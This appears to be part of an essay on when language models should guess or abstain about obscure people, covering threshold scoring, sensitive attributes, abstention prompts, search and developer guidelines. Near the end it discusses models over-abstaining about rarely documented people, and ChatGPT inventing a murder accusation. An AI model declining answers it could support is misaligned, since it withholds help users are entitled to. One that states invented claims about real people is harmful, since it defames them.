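If the model can only answer or abstain, the choice depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in their instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth, on average,

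p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t. The table applies the rule to the surveyor and to a stranger's birthday.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | "A" for a surveyor (70%) | A stranger's birthday (0.3%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | +0.70 | +0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.40 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | −8.97 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

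Whether a guess is worthwhile therefore depends on the threshold. Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would match the harm it does in practice, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold is useful if the test instructions include it, since a single model can then do best at every threshold.

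The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose post-training has raised its confidence in "A" from an accurate 70% to 98%. At a threshold of 0.9, the inflated confidence implies that a guess would earn 0.80 points on average, but it would actually lose 2 points.

The rule also doesn't depend on where the confidence comes from. If 95% of the people with a certain name type were born in A, answering "A" scores +0.50 points on average, even at a threshold of 0.9. Someone who objects to judging individuals by group averages would still object to this answer, and all the errors would be about the 5% born elsewhere.

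### What a model should never guess

For some attributes, no group average could justify a guess. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model should guess only if its confidence is at least L/(L + 1). Someone who thinks a false accusation of murder does at least 999 times as much harm as a correct answer does good should therefore require at least 99.9% confidence, which a person's name and occupation can't justify.

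A high threshold isn't enough when a correct guess is also harmful. If a model correctly guesses that a named person is gay or has a serious illness, it may expose something the person had good reason to keep private. The GDPR gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, and sex life or orientation, and it separately restricts data about criminal convictions. These categories are a sensible starting point for a list of things models mustn't guess, although the law doesn't present them as one.

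The fourth reply isn't suitable for such attributes. If a user asks whether a particular man is gay, giving a percentage for men like him invites the user to speculate. It would be better to decline, and to give group figures only when someone asks about the group.

Denials can be guesses too. A model that says someone has no criminal record will usually be right, because most people have none, but it has no evidence about this person. An employer who relies on that answer could be badly misled.

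Birthplace is a borderline case because its sensitivity depends on why someone asks. A genealogist asking where a long-dead surveyor was born has an ordinary historical question, but when a recruiter asks about an applicant, guessing a birthplace from the name comes close to guessing ethnic origin. Purpose also matters in research. To check whether a lender treats groups differently, a researcher might estimate applicants' ethnicity from their names and publish only totals. The researcher would still need to handle errors carefully, but the published results wouldn't label any individual.

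### Encouraging models to abstain

Developers and users have tried several ways to make models guess less. The simplest is to tell a model that it may say "I don't know". *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a more detailed prompt that offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The detailed prompt also has the model state its confidence and lists five principles, including not to make assumptions without evidence.

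With these payoffs, answering is better than abstaining when 2p − 1 is above 0.4, that is, when p is above 70%. Answering "A" for one of the surveyors would be exactly as good as abstaining.

After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess anyway, to count how many correct answers it had withheld. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong share of answers given | Share of correct answers withheld |
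| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 1% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Keep only the most confident answers | 56% | 32% | 18% |

With simple permission, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. With the I-CALM prompt, Llama answered 45%, but about half of those answers were wrong. The method in the last row of the table discards the answers with the lowest stated confidence after the model has given them. This worked slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini, but I-CALM did better for Llama and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

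The models didn't follow the payoffs exactly. If GPT-5 mini had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong, but 36% were. In another test, without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. Answering then made sense only above 99% confidence, but the share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. The stated rewards seem to work more as a hint that abstaining is acceptable than as numbers the model calculates with.

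Zong and colleagues also compared results for the most popular third of the facts and the least popular third. I-CALM lowered the share of wrong answers by 11 percentage points for common facts and 12 for rare ones, compared with a prompt that gave no reward for abstaining. But GPT-5 mini was still wrong in about 53% of its answers about rare facts. These results may not carry over to obscure people, because the popularity measure, a PopQA field, refers to the answer rather than the subject of the question. An obscure surveyor's birth in France would count as a common fact because France is popular.

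Stated confidence was also less reliable for rare facts. With the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini's expected calibration error on the questions it answered was 0.08 for common facts and 0.25 for rare ones. For GPT-4o mini the figures were 0.26 and 0.51. The probabilities a model gives for the surveyor's birthplace may therefore be inaccurate, and they still need to be tested. Still, Holtdirk and colleagues' survey experiments suggest that a stated distribution can be a better basis for imputation than a single answer.

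Developers can also train models on examples where the right response is "I don't know". Kang and colleagues showed that this can work if the examples match what the model doesn't know. But developers often identify those gaps by checking which questions the model gets wrong, and this method is unreliable when the prior is strong. If a developer checked the 100 surveyors this way, the 70 correct fill-ins would count as knowledge and only the other 30 would be labeled "I don't know". The model can't tell the two groups apart, so it would learn that "A" is usually the right response. The name-only baseline would be a better check.

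More abstention would also disadvantage the people and places that encyclopedias and newspapers neglect, because a model that declines whenever an entity is rarely documented will decline most often about them. A user could get a full account of a famous physicist and nothing about a local one, even when the model has learned a few facts about the local physicist. Some models may already do this, since those that abstained most in Jung and Gonen's tests also tended to abstain about real things. Ideally, a model should leave out the claims it can't support but still discuss the person.

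### When the model can search

Web search can replace a guess with a fact, and for many little-known people it is probably the most useful remedy. noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped calling the Norwegian man a murderer after OpenAI added web search for questions about people.

Search didn't make the answers reliable, though. In *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025), TechCrunch describes asking about the same man twice. ChatGPT first said it couldn't find any information, but displayed photos of several different people. The second time, it called him a Norwegian musician and songwriter and named an album. The photos apparently came from sites that included the music websites SoundCloud and Discogs, so ChatGPT may have mixed him up with a musician it found there.

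A search that finds nothing gives the model a clear reason to abstain, and one that finds many independent pages usually gives it the answer. The hard cases are in between. Suppose a search finds one page about a surveyor with the right name who was born in B, and there is a 50% chance that it is about the right person. If it isn't, the model is back to the 70/20/10 split:

Chance of B = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%

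Chance of A = 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%

This is shrinkage applied to a category. The group still affects the guess because the report is uncertain. "B" is now the best guess, but a model that states it without qualification and cites the page would be wrong 40% of the time. If the chance of a correct match were below one in three, "A" would still be the better guess.

The page could also contain a mistake, and for an obscure person there may be no other page that contradicts it. It may even repeat a model's earlier guess. If someone publishes a chatbot's biography of the surveyor, a model could later find "born in A" in a search and use it as a source. If two websites had copied the claim, they would look like independent sources that agree.

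Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" when a search finds no clear answer.

### What developers ask of their models

Two large developers favor stating uncertainty in their published guidelines. In October 2026 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of its five core values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the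 old one in philosophy and practice.

Earlier versions of the Model Spec ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Saying "probably A" about each of the 100 surveyors would produce 70 hedged right answers, which rank above no answer, and 30 hedged wrong answers, which rank below it. The ranking isn't enough to determine whether this is better than giving no answer, because it doesn't include how much worse one outcome is than another, which the threshold rule specifies.

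OpenAI (2025) committed to protecting people's privacy when they interact with AI. Earlier versions of the Model Spec also prohibited models from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. These rules mainly cover disclosing true information. But the Norwegian man's complaint is about an invented crime, and a model could avoid inventing one only by recognizing that it has no evidence.

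Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should be calibrated and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It would overstate its confidence about the surveyor's birthplace if it answered only "A", but it also shouldn't say only "I don't know" when it has information about the group.
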